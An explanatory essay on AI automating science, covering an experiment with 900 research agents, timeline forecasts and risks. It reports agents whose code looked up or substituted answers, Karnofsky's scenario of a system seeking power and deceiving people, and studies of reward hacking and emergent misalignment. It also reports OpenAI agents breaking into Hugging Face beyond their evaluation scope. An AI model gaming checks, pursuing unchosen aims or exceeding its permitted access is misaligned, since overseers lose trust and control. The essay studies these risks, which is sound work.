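The largest test of AI agents as a research community ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026. More than 900 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server run by alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and posted 936 studies with their code and data. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the test, and Maier (2026) summarises the preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Most of the studies were about fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

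People chose the research topics and provided the computing budget, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and that nobody has fully verified it. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Some of the agents' habits compare well with human practice. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents' own communities came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited both equally often. Human researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so others waste time repeating the same failures.

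The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints on similar subjects. Two AI judges scored them out of ten without knowing who had written them. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Criterion | Agent papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
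| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Maier reports that the agents' overall lead in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. A well-designed procedure may therefore have mattered more than the agents' general ability. The lead is also less certain because the judges read only the text, and the same experiment gives good reasons to distrust AI judges that work this way.

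### Checking by reading and checking by running code

In the final week, one of the laboratories founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In one test, referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judges mishandled text whose words had been scrambled.

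Testing criticisms by running code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Without these tests, authors could have dismissed serious criticisms as easily as mistaken ones.

When the usual referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor also read the code of three submissions and found a mismatch between code and claims in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, a different agent checked its own submission and found that answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the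 paper.

The agents were worse at working out what their results meant. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can miss a real effect, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors, caused by exceeding a request limit, as evidence that a model's self-improvement had collapsed. Rerunning the code would reproduce the same graph, so finding the mistake required checking where the numbers came from.

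### New ideas and the range of topics

The gap in novelty looks small in the judges' scores but much larger in a detailed comparison. Many of the agents studied continual learning, or how AI can learn new things without losing old abilities. Maier reports that 90% of 166 human papers on the subject introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Of the human papers, 76% included a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. In most of the agent studies, the agents only identified a problem in a test they had built themselves.

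This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, which look for new contributions, while the agents' studies had not been selected in a similar way. The agents also used small models, which limited what they could discover. A fairer test would compare the agents' studies with all submitted human papers, including rejected ones. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 90% to 20%.

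Adding more agents did not widen the search. The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores concentrated on the approach that scored best early on instead of exploring alternatives. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, which gave them similar blind spots. Using models from several companies may help less than expected, because leading models tend to propose similar hypotheses when given the same question.

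Such duplication would limit what copies of an AI researcher could add to progress. Citation chains in the experiment were also no longer than expected by chance, so there is little sign that the agents built on one another's findings over several steps. Better coordination might solve part of the problem. ERA's search algorithm is designed to return to neglected branches, and a manager AI could similarly assign agents to neglected topics if it could identify which were worth studying.

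For now, people make most of those judgements. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI, AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, and people then helped choose the 48 that were presented, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.* In the alphaXiv experiment, people also had to go through the studies afterwards to decide which results deserved attention. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

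### Who does each step

The division of work varies between fields and systems. The table describes what these experiments suggest about research in late 2026.

| Step | AI unaided | AI with human help | Still mainly human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study | Picks questions within a topic it is given | Suggests research directions | Setting priorities and budgets |
| Forming hypotheses | Proposes testable ideas, often close to existing work | Proposes drug candidates for scientists to choose from | Introducing major new concepts |
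| Experiments on computers | Writes and runs code, with some serious errors | Improves programs against a score that people define | Deciding what the score should measure |
| Physical experiments | Little beyond specialised robotic systems | Plans tests and analyses the results | Most laboratory work and all clinical trials |
| Interpreting results | Calculates statistics and summarises findings | Suggests explanations | Judging what a result means |
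| Writing papers | Drafts complete papers | Revises in response to comments | Taking responsibility for the claims |
| Checking | Checks formal proofs and reruns code | Reviews papers for people to assess | Making sure that the test matches the question |
| Selecting important results | Makes a rough first selection | Narrows the list for human reviewers | Deciding which findings deserve further work |

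## Forecasting when science will be automated

PASTA does not exist yet, since people still choose the problems and run most physical experiments. Karnofsky asked when AI will be able to automate scientific and technological progress, an ability with very large consequences. Many people instead imagine advanced AI arriving when a machine resembles a person, for example by holding a convincing conversation. The choice of target can move a forecast by decades, because a system could pass for human long before it could run a research programme, or the other way round.

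Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave similar advice in 2016. He recommended forecasting what machines can do rather than how they do it, because economic incentives favour a capability more strongly than any one technique for achieving it. He also gave a precise definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that would match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that US labour statisticians list. The system would need no more than six months of training and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as the worker.

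Surveys have used the same name for a stricter standard that covers every task. Muehlhauser's numbers are easy to change for other purposes. He suggested using 70% of occupations at human cost to study jobs. For PASTA, a forecaster could keep only the research occupations and set the cost near a scientist's salary.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that by the time AI matches people in the last occupation on such a list, it will probably be far better than people in most of the others. AI could therefore have much of its effect on the world before it meets a strict definition.

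### The lack of a simple trend

The easiest forecast would extend a trend in AI capabilities. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky imagined AI passing a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to earning a PhD and doing Nobel-worthy research. If these steps came at regular intervals, forecasters could estimate the date of the last one decades ahead.

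AI has not developed in that order. Programs played chess at a superhuman level in 1997, long before any could reliably tell dogs from cats in photographs. Karnofsky also found that AI researchers disagreed completely about the same result, with one calling it huge and another minor. He doubted that anyone could define a scale of capability that experts would accept.

He looked instead for a measurable quantity that might predict a sudden change. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone who knows that it was at 70°F earlier and boils at 212°F can predict them. For AI, he had in mind the size and cost of the systems that developers can train. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that nobody knows how large or expensive a system would have to be to automate science.

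### Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky estimated when transformative AI would be developed and explained his methods. By "transformative AI" he meant something close to PASTA.

| Basis | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
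| Priors from past research effort | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two in three |

He used his judgement to combine the methods and gave the most weight to biological anchors. The methods forecast differently defined kinds of AI, but he thought each kind was at least as capable as PASTA, so the dates should, if anything, be a little late for PASTA.

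*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check of these figures, concluded that they were reasonable given the reports Karnofsky cited. This supports his summary of the reports more than the reports themselves. The agreement between the survey and biological anchors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser suspected that well-known extrapolations of computing power had influenced many of the experts who answered surveys.

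### Biological anchors

Cotra's report asks when someone will be able to afford to train an AI system that can do the hardest tasks people do. Karnofsky explains the main version of the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does, and assume that the AI system needs to be about ten times as large because it may be less efficient.
2. Estimate how many attempts at a task the system needs in order to learn it, and how long each attempt lasts.
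3. Work out the compute that this training would take.
4. Project when that compute will cost no more than an AI developer can spend.

The cost of training depends heavily on how long each attempt at a task takes. A million attempts add up to about 12 days of thinking if each takes a second, and 114 years if each takes an hour. If each attempt took days, weeks or months, training in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra projected that developers might eventually spend a trillion dollars or more. To reach a trillion, the cost would have to fall a millionfold, or about 20 halvings. Cheaper hardware and more efficient software would both contribute.

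Cotra averaged several comparisons with biology because it is uncertain which one is right. One used the computation done by all animals throughout evolution, which Karnofsky considered a very cautious assumption. She also assigned a 10% chance to every comparison being too low.

Reviewers argued most about how long each training attempt must be. An AI system can write an essay by adding one good sentence at a time, so it may not need to practise on a million whole essays. If research can also be divided into short steps, training would take much less compute than the longer estimates imply. Language models have since given this view some support, because they learn largely by predicting the next word and can now complete tasks that take people hours. But this does not show that choosing a research programme can be divided in the same way.

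Critics have objected that something other than compute may limit progress. They argue that developers also need a way for AI to practise the task, and that an AI cannot make a million attempts at founding a new branch of physics. Others doubt that trial and error can produce human reasoning. Karnofsky replied that a missing breakthrough would make the forecast too early only if researchers failed to find it for decades despite growing amounts of money and talent. He also thought that AI less capable than PASTA might earn enough money, or improve computing enough, to bring about PASTA sooner.

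### Inputs that events have overtaken

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and concluded that she was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly hardware would become cheaper. Her largest error was about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%.

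Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

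Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, which combines the quantity of compute with the efficiency of the methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the required growth at about twelve factors of ten, which would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than this simple calculation implies because her model combined many assumptions about requirements and spending.

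Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities relied heavily on Cotra's original inputs, so they are now more useful for understanding his reasoning than for predicting when PASTA will arrive.

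*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part of the forecast was estimating how much compute advanced AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander replies that the requirement matters less than the growth rate. At 10.7-fold a year, needing ten times as much compute delays the date by only about a year, and a thousand times as much delays it by about three. This is correct as long as growth continues at that rate, but if spending or electricity supplies stopped growing, the same errors would delay the date by many more years. Nobody can check the requirement until someone builds such a system.

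Karnofsky had defended the method more modestly in a later post, as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. As a bound, it has held up fairly well. It gave people a reason to take AI within decades seriously when the most capable systems were still poor at most intellectual work.

### Priors and the burden of proof

Karnofsky also asked how strong the evidence about AI must be before anyone should believe that transformative AI will arrive this century, which he called the burden of proof. He started with the objection that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. If humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and lasts as long again, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

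He replied that this century is not a random choice, because civilisation is about 10,000 years old and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. If people were to found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, each century would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one that mattered. His own estimate for this century was 15% to 30%, more than 100 times as high, so he accepted that he needed specific evidence about AI to justify it.

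A separate report estimated the starting probability from how long people have tried to build such AI. It adapted a classic puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on every day so far. In the simplest solution, the chance of a first success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 it had gone 65 years without success. The formula gives a chance of about 19% for the following 15 years. After 2,000 years without success, it would give less than 1%. It also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is too generous for a hard research problem. The report used modified versions of the formula and estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

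Those figures are deliberately calculated without considering what AI can do, so they are a poor forecast by themselves. But they show that decades of failure don't make success in the next few decades very unlikely. This holds even if people have in some sense been trying since civilisation began, because most of the research time and nearly all the compute are recent.

Karnofsky considered two further reasons for doubt. Economic growth has been steady, which made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036, and AI has a reputation for hype. Muehlhauser studied past predictions and found that optimism about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that writers often exaggerate even that episode. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Past hype therefore justifies some caution, but there has not been a long series of failed forecasts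 of PASTA.

### How wording changes expert answers

Karnofsky used a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, with answers from 352 AI researchers. The survey team randomly assigned the researchers to groups and worded the questions differently for each group, so expertise is unlikely to explain any differences between the groups' answers.

| Event | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") | About 2061 |
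| Machines can automate AI research | About 2104 |
| All occupations are fully automatable ("full automation of labour") | About 2138 |

Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers could do every job, so all occupations should be automated soon after such machines arrive. But the researchers put the two events 77 years apart. Karnofsky concluded that they had not thought very hard about the questions. The wording may also have led them to picture different things. "Every task" could suggest one very capable machine, whereas "all occupations" could make people think of the particular jobs that seem hardest to automate.

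Taken literally, the experts' answers imply contradictory dates for PASTA. It can't arrive before machines automate AI research (2104 in their answers) or after machines do every task (2061). Averaging more experts' answers would not fix this, because a misleading question affects all of them in the same direction.

Muehlhauser suggested that experts with no clear idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems reckless and a longer one seems too pessimistic. In the forecasts he examined, the median date had moved about a year later for each year that passed. He thought only very wide ranges were justified, and gave a 70% chance that high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years away.

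### Current forecasts

Many recent forecasts are about steps towards PASTA. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on the Automated Coder, its term for AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update moved its dates slightly earlier. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

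OpenAI has set itself a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The date indicates the company's ambition but not the probability of success. OpenAI would also be the first to judge whether it had succeeded, as it was with its research intern.

Other forecasts are about more general abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast gave an 80% chance of the panel agreeing that such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the median year was 2050. Together, these figures suggest a roughly 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. Metaculus forecasters were predicting that the first general AI system, as the site defines it, would arrive in October 2032.

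| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Would it be PASTA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No, a step within one field |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | No, a step within one field |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | No, a step within AI research |
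| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | No, a step within AI research |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One program passes tests of conversation, model building, expert knowledge and programming | October 2032 | Not necessarily, as it need not make discoveries |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | Nearly, but without laboratory work |

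The dates in the table are for different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone could consistently expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone in 2050 if they also expected a slow transition between the two. The forecasters also disagree about the speed of AI progress, but nobody can tell how much of the difference in dates comes from that disagreement until they all forecast the same event.

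### Extrapolating a trend that AI is changing

Chan and colleagues base their date on METR's measure of task length, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The choice of trend greatly changes the forecast. If AI could complete 16-hour tasks half the time in early 2026, the task length 27 months later, in mid-2028, would be about six weeks of work with doubling every seven months, about ten months with doubling every four months, and about four years with doubling every three months. All three results depend on METR's tidy tasks, which overstate how well AI handles real research.

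The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because the uplift required for the Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the required task length. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. The group assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, since an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing.

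Kokotajlo's central guesses are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 when counted from August 2026. Other plausible inputs give different dates.

| Uplift now | Uplift required | Doubling time | Resulting date |
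|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | February 2030 |

The current uplift of 4 is the average Anthropic staff reported in April, and 1.2 is the upper end of the estimate in a METR study. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The required uplift of 32 comes from the group's full model. The ten-month doubling time is only an illustration of slower progress.

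The group also extrapolated task length and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one. The forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views. All three methods also assume that recent growth will continue in some form, so a shortage of chips or data could make them all wrong.

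Trends become harder to use once AI contributes to the progress they measure. The group's earlier model assumed that AI was advancing at the pace people would have achieved alone, which is no longer safe to assume. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and task length doubles three times a year. A forecaster who leaves out AI's contribution and thinks compute grew only fivefold will calculate that each tenfold increase brings 4.3 doublings. Applying that rate to the actual tenfold growth counts AI's help twice and predicts 4.3 doublings a year instead of three.

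A straight trend line can also be too cautious if AI's help is growing and the line reflects years when that help was small. It can be too optimistic if growth slows. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, but the group expects the revenue of leading AI companies to grow five- to sevenfold a year. To improve on a trend line, forecasters have to estimate separately how much progress comes from people, compute and AI, and then how each will change. That takes far more data than a trend line does, and AI companies hold most of that data.

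### From automated AI research to PASTA

Forecasts of the Automated Coder leave out much of the progress needed to reach PASTA. AI would still have to learn to choose AI research projects, then master other sciences, and then do or direct their physical work. The AI Futures Project also has a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's closest milestone to PASTA, but it doesn't include manual work.

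The group's model provides little information about how long other industries would take. When Halstead adjusted its results, he allowed for faster hardware research by limiting the time between the two milestones. Each simulation used a limit of two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown obstacles would make the transition last at least six months. These are sensible ways to represent ignorance, but the answer depends heavily on judgement.

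Forecasts of the two dates can even differ in opposite directions. Compared with Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, a commenter on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder earlier but expert-level AI later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the transition driven by AI research to take much longer than in *AI 2027*. It also complains that forecasters do not always make clear which outcome their updates refer to.

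Forecasting the stages separately shows where people disagree. If someone accepts Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and thinks there is a 50% chance that everything else needed for PASTA follows within six years, they should give PASTA a probability of at least 30% by January 2036. That is three times the minimum that Karnofsky gave in 2021. If they put the chance of such a quick transition at only 10%, these cases contribute 6%. Evidence about how quickly AI learns slow experimental sciences would help settle which estimate is right much more than new evidence about programming.

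### Signs that would settle a forecast

Some forecasts are already easy to check. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI and its partners compared people's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The AI Futures Project similarly compares the detailed predictions in *AI 2027* with later measurements. In August 2026, it judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

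Indicators can also fail to measure what they were chosen to measure. One of the scenario's least accurate predictions was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey the group had chosen showed no increase, but the group thought AI had clearly become more prominent and now wonders whether it picked the wrong measure. A long-range forecast therefore needs several indicators that could disagree with one another.

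For AI research, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. They concede that the start of an intelligence explosion still has no precise definition. Tests for each stage can combine their indicators with Muehlhauser's limits on skill and cost and Karnofsky's concern about whether the supply of people limits progress.

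| Stage | Evidence that would settle the forecast |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Leading AI companies would give up their software engineers before their AI, according to staff who answer the same question every year |
| Fully automated AI research | In controlled trials, teams of AI systems improve models as quickly without human researchers as with them |
| PASTA | The same is true in a range of sciences, including several that depend on physical experiments, at no more than the cost of human teams |
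| Explosive growth | World output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year |

The test for PASTA is whether adding people still speeds up the work. Independent judges would need to choose the sciences in advance, because companies could otherwise pick the ones where AI did best. The judges would also have to follow each trial long enough to see whether the AI teams chose good problems, which could take years in biology. AI might pass much earlier in mathematics, and the delay between passing in mathematics and in biology would be the first direct measurement of how far PASTA lags behind AI's success in digital research.

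## The dangers of a sudden acceleration in science

PASTA would speed up both harmful and useful research, perhaps too quickly for laws and defences to adjust. Karnofsky warned that the systems might have aims their makers did not choose. Other concerns are that people might misuse the systems, that dangerous technologies might arrive before the defences against them, and that a state or company might turn a short lead into lasting dominance. A slower arrival would remedy any danger that would disappear if PASTA took fifty years to arrive, but it would only give people more time to deal with the rest.

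### Aims that nobody chose

Karnofsky bases his argument on how developers train AI. The chess program AlphaZero learned by trial and error, which produced a vast set of numbers in which nobody can look up an idea such as "Try not to lose my queen". If developers trained PASTA in the same way, they might know that it advanced science without knowing its aims.

In Karnofsky's example, advancing technology and making money often bring more electric power under a system's direct control, so the system gets a positive training signal whenever it gains such control. It then begins to aim at electric power itself. As long as this aim leads to the same actions as the intended one, its developers see only a system that is good at research. They might not notice the difference until the system has become quite powerful. Karnofsky compares this to human evolution, which selected people for passing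 on their genes and produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

He also considered less peculiar aims. A system in the habit of advancing science whenever it could might try to fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to science, and one trained to make money might keep accumulating resources. To achieve their aims, such systems might deceive people, break into critical computer systems or develop weapons. Systems with different aims might also fight one another.

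The argument assumes that training can reward a system's results but not the aim behind them. Suppose a system completes 1,000 successful research projects in training, and 990 of them also increase its electricity supply. Only the other ten could teach it to value research over electricity. Developers could add more projects like those ten, but they would first have to suspect that the system might value electricity, and do the same for everything else that tends to accompany success. The argument also assumes that training gives the system a stable aim that it pursues consistently in new situations.

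The strongest doubt concerns this second assumption. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

An AI model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In tests of models from 2025 on science questions, programming and AI safety, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of highly capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit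 of a wrong goal.

This counts against the electric-power example, because a system could gain control of a large electricity supply only through a long series of actions that all served the same end. But erratic errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. Suppose a system's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4, so variance makes up 80% of its error. If 25 copies made independent errors and their owners averaged the answers, the variance would fall to 0.16 and bias would make up 86% of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers makes the remaining errors more consistent. PASTA could consist of many copies that check each other, so the whole might be more consistent than any one copy. The effect would be smaller in practice, because copies of one model share many errors and averaging can't undo the damage from an action already taken.

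Experiments on trial-and-error training give mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat for reward and sometimes found new ways to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, but did not become more broadly misaligned. The post also summarises a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained in the company's real programming environments did develop strong and consistent misalignment. Training can evidently teach a system to seek the reward instead of what its developers wanted. It is still unclear whether this grows into a lasting aim that extends far beyond the training tasks, and the answer may depend on details of the training.

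Automating AI research would make it harder to correct an AI system that has the wrong aim. Chan and colleagues point out that people who are less involved in the research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. A misaligned system might also tamper with the development of its successors. Such a system may also be hard to contain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation acted outside their intended scope and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though this does not show that they had a lasting aim of their own.

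This danger comes mainly from PASTA itself, since a system with the wrong aim would be dangerous even if it had taken fifty years to build. A fast arrival would increase the danger, because developers might replace each generation of systems before anyone had finished studying it.

### Weapons in human hands

People could use PASTA to develop weapons even if it had no aims of its own. Much of the concern is about biological weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore can't remove the dangerous knowledge without also losing much of the medical benefit.

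Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise. Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a pathogen if able to, and 10,000 people have the necessary skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. Nobody knows the real figures, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection.

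The best direct evidence on whether AI supplies the skill comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

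In a trial run by the non-profit Active Site, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the much lower rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

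The results on individual tasks were more informative. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and in a pooled analysis they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Even the participants who completed all the core tasks did not show that they could run a project from start to finish, because Hong and colleagues set up the laboratory, supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate.

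Written tests had suggested a larger benefit. A member of the trial team wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the same kind of test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may not have used the same models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that novices using a model do much worse than the model could alone. They may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

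These results all concern mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, later went back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked closely at one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got an important part of the planning right, and only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had ended up with a plan that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage might have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that future trials could find a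 larger benefit, though only a new laboratory trial can confirm this.

Even a repeat of the trial with current models would provide little evidence about PASTA, which would not need a novice to ask good questions or, if it included robots, to do the lab work. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who could judge the answers better and might gain more from them. States already employ such people. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that Anthropic received requests about pathogens and that these requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad. In the same analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged that today's chatbots add relatively little to the risk, but thought that models built for biological research could change this.

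An AI agent could also take a dangerous path that nobody asked for as a step towards a permitted goal. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

The danger of misuse would exist however quickly PASTA arrived, because it depends on what PASTA could do and who could use it. A slower arrival would help only if governments and companies used the extra time to build safeguards. The leading AI companies already block suspicious requests and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. However, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that in biology a fairly small model trained on specialised data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Safeguards on the largest general models would not prevent the misuse of a small specialised model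 that someone else had built.

### Threats that arrive before defences

Most new dangers prompt someone to work on a defence, and PASTA could speed up that work too, but defences often need more than research. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

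Suppose infections double every week, and a vaccine takes two weeks to design and ten weeks to make and distribute. Infections would grow about 4,000-fold before the vaccine reached people. If AI designed the vaccine instantly, they would still grow about 1,000-fold. The faster design would be well worth having, but most of the delay would remain.

Faster research can reverse the order in which a threat and its defence arrive. In the table's invented example, work on both starts in the same year, and only research speeds up.

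| Technology | Research needed at today's pace | Building needed | Ready at today's pace | Ready if research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 10 years | 5 years | Year 15 | Year 6 |
| Threat that spreads by itself | 20 years | None | Year 20 | Year 2 |
| Threat that needs factories | 20 years | 5 years | Year 25 | Year 7 |

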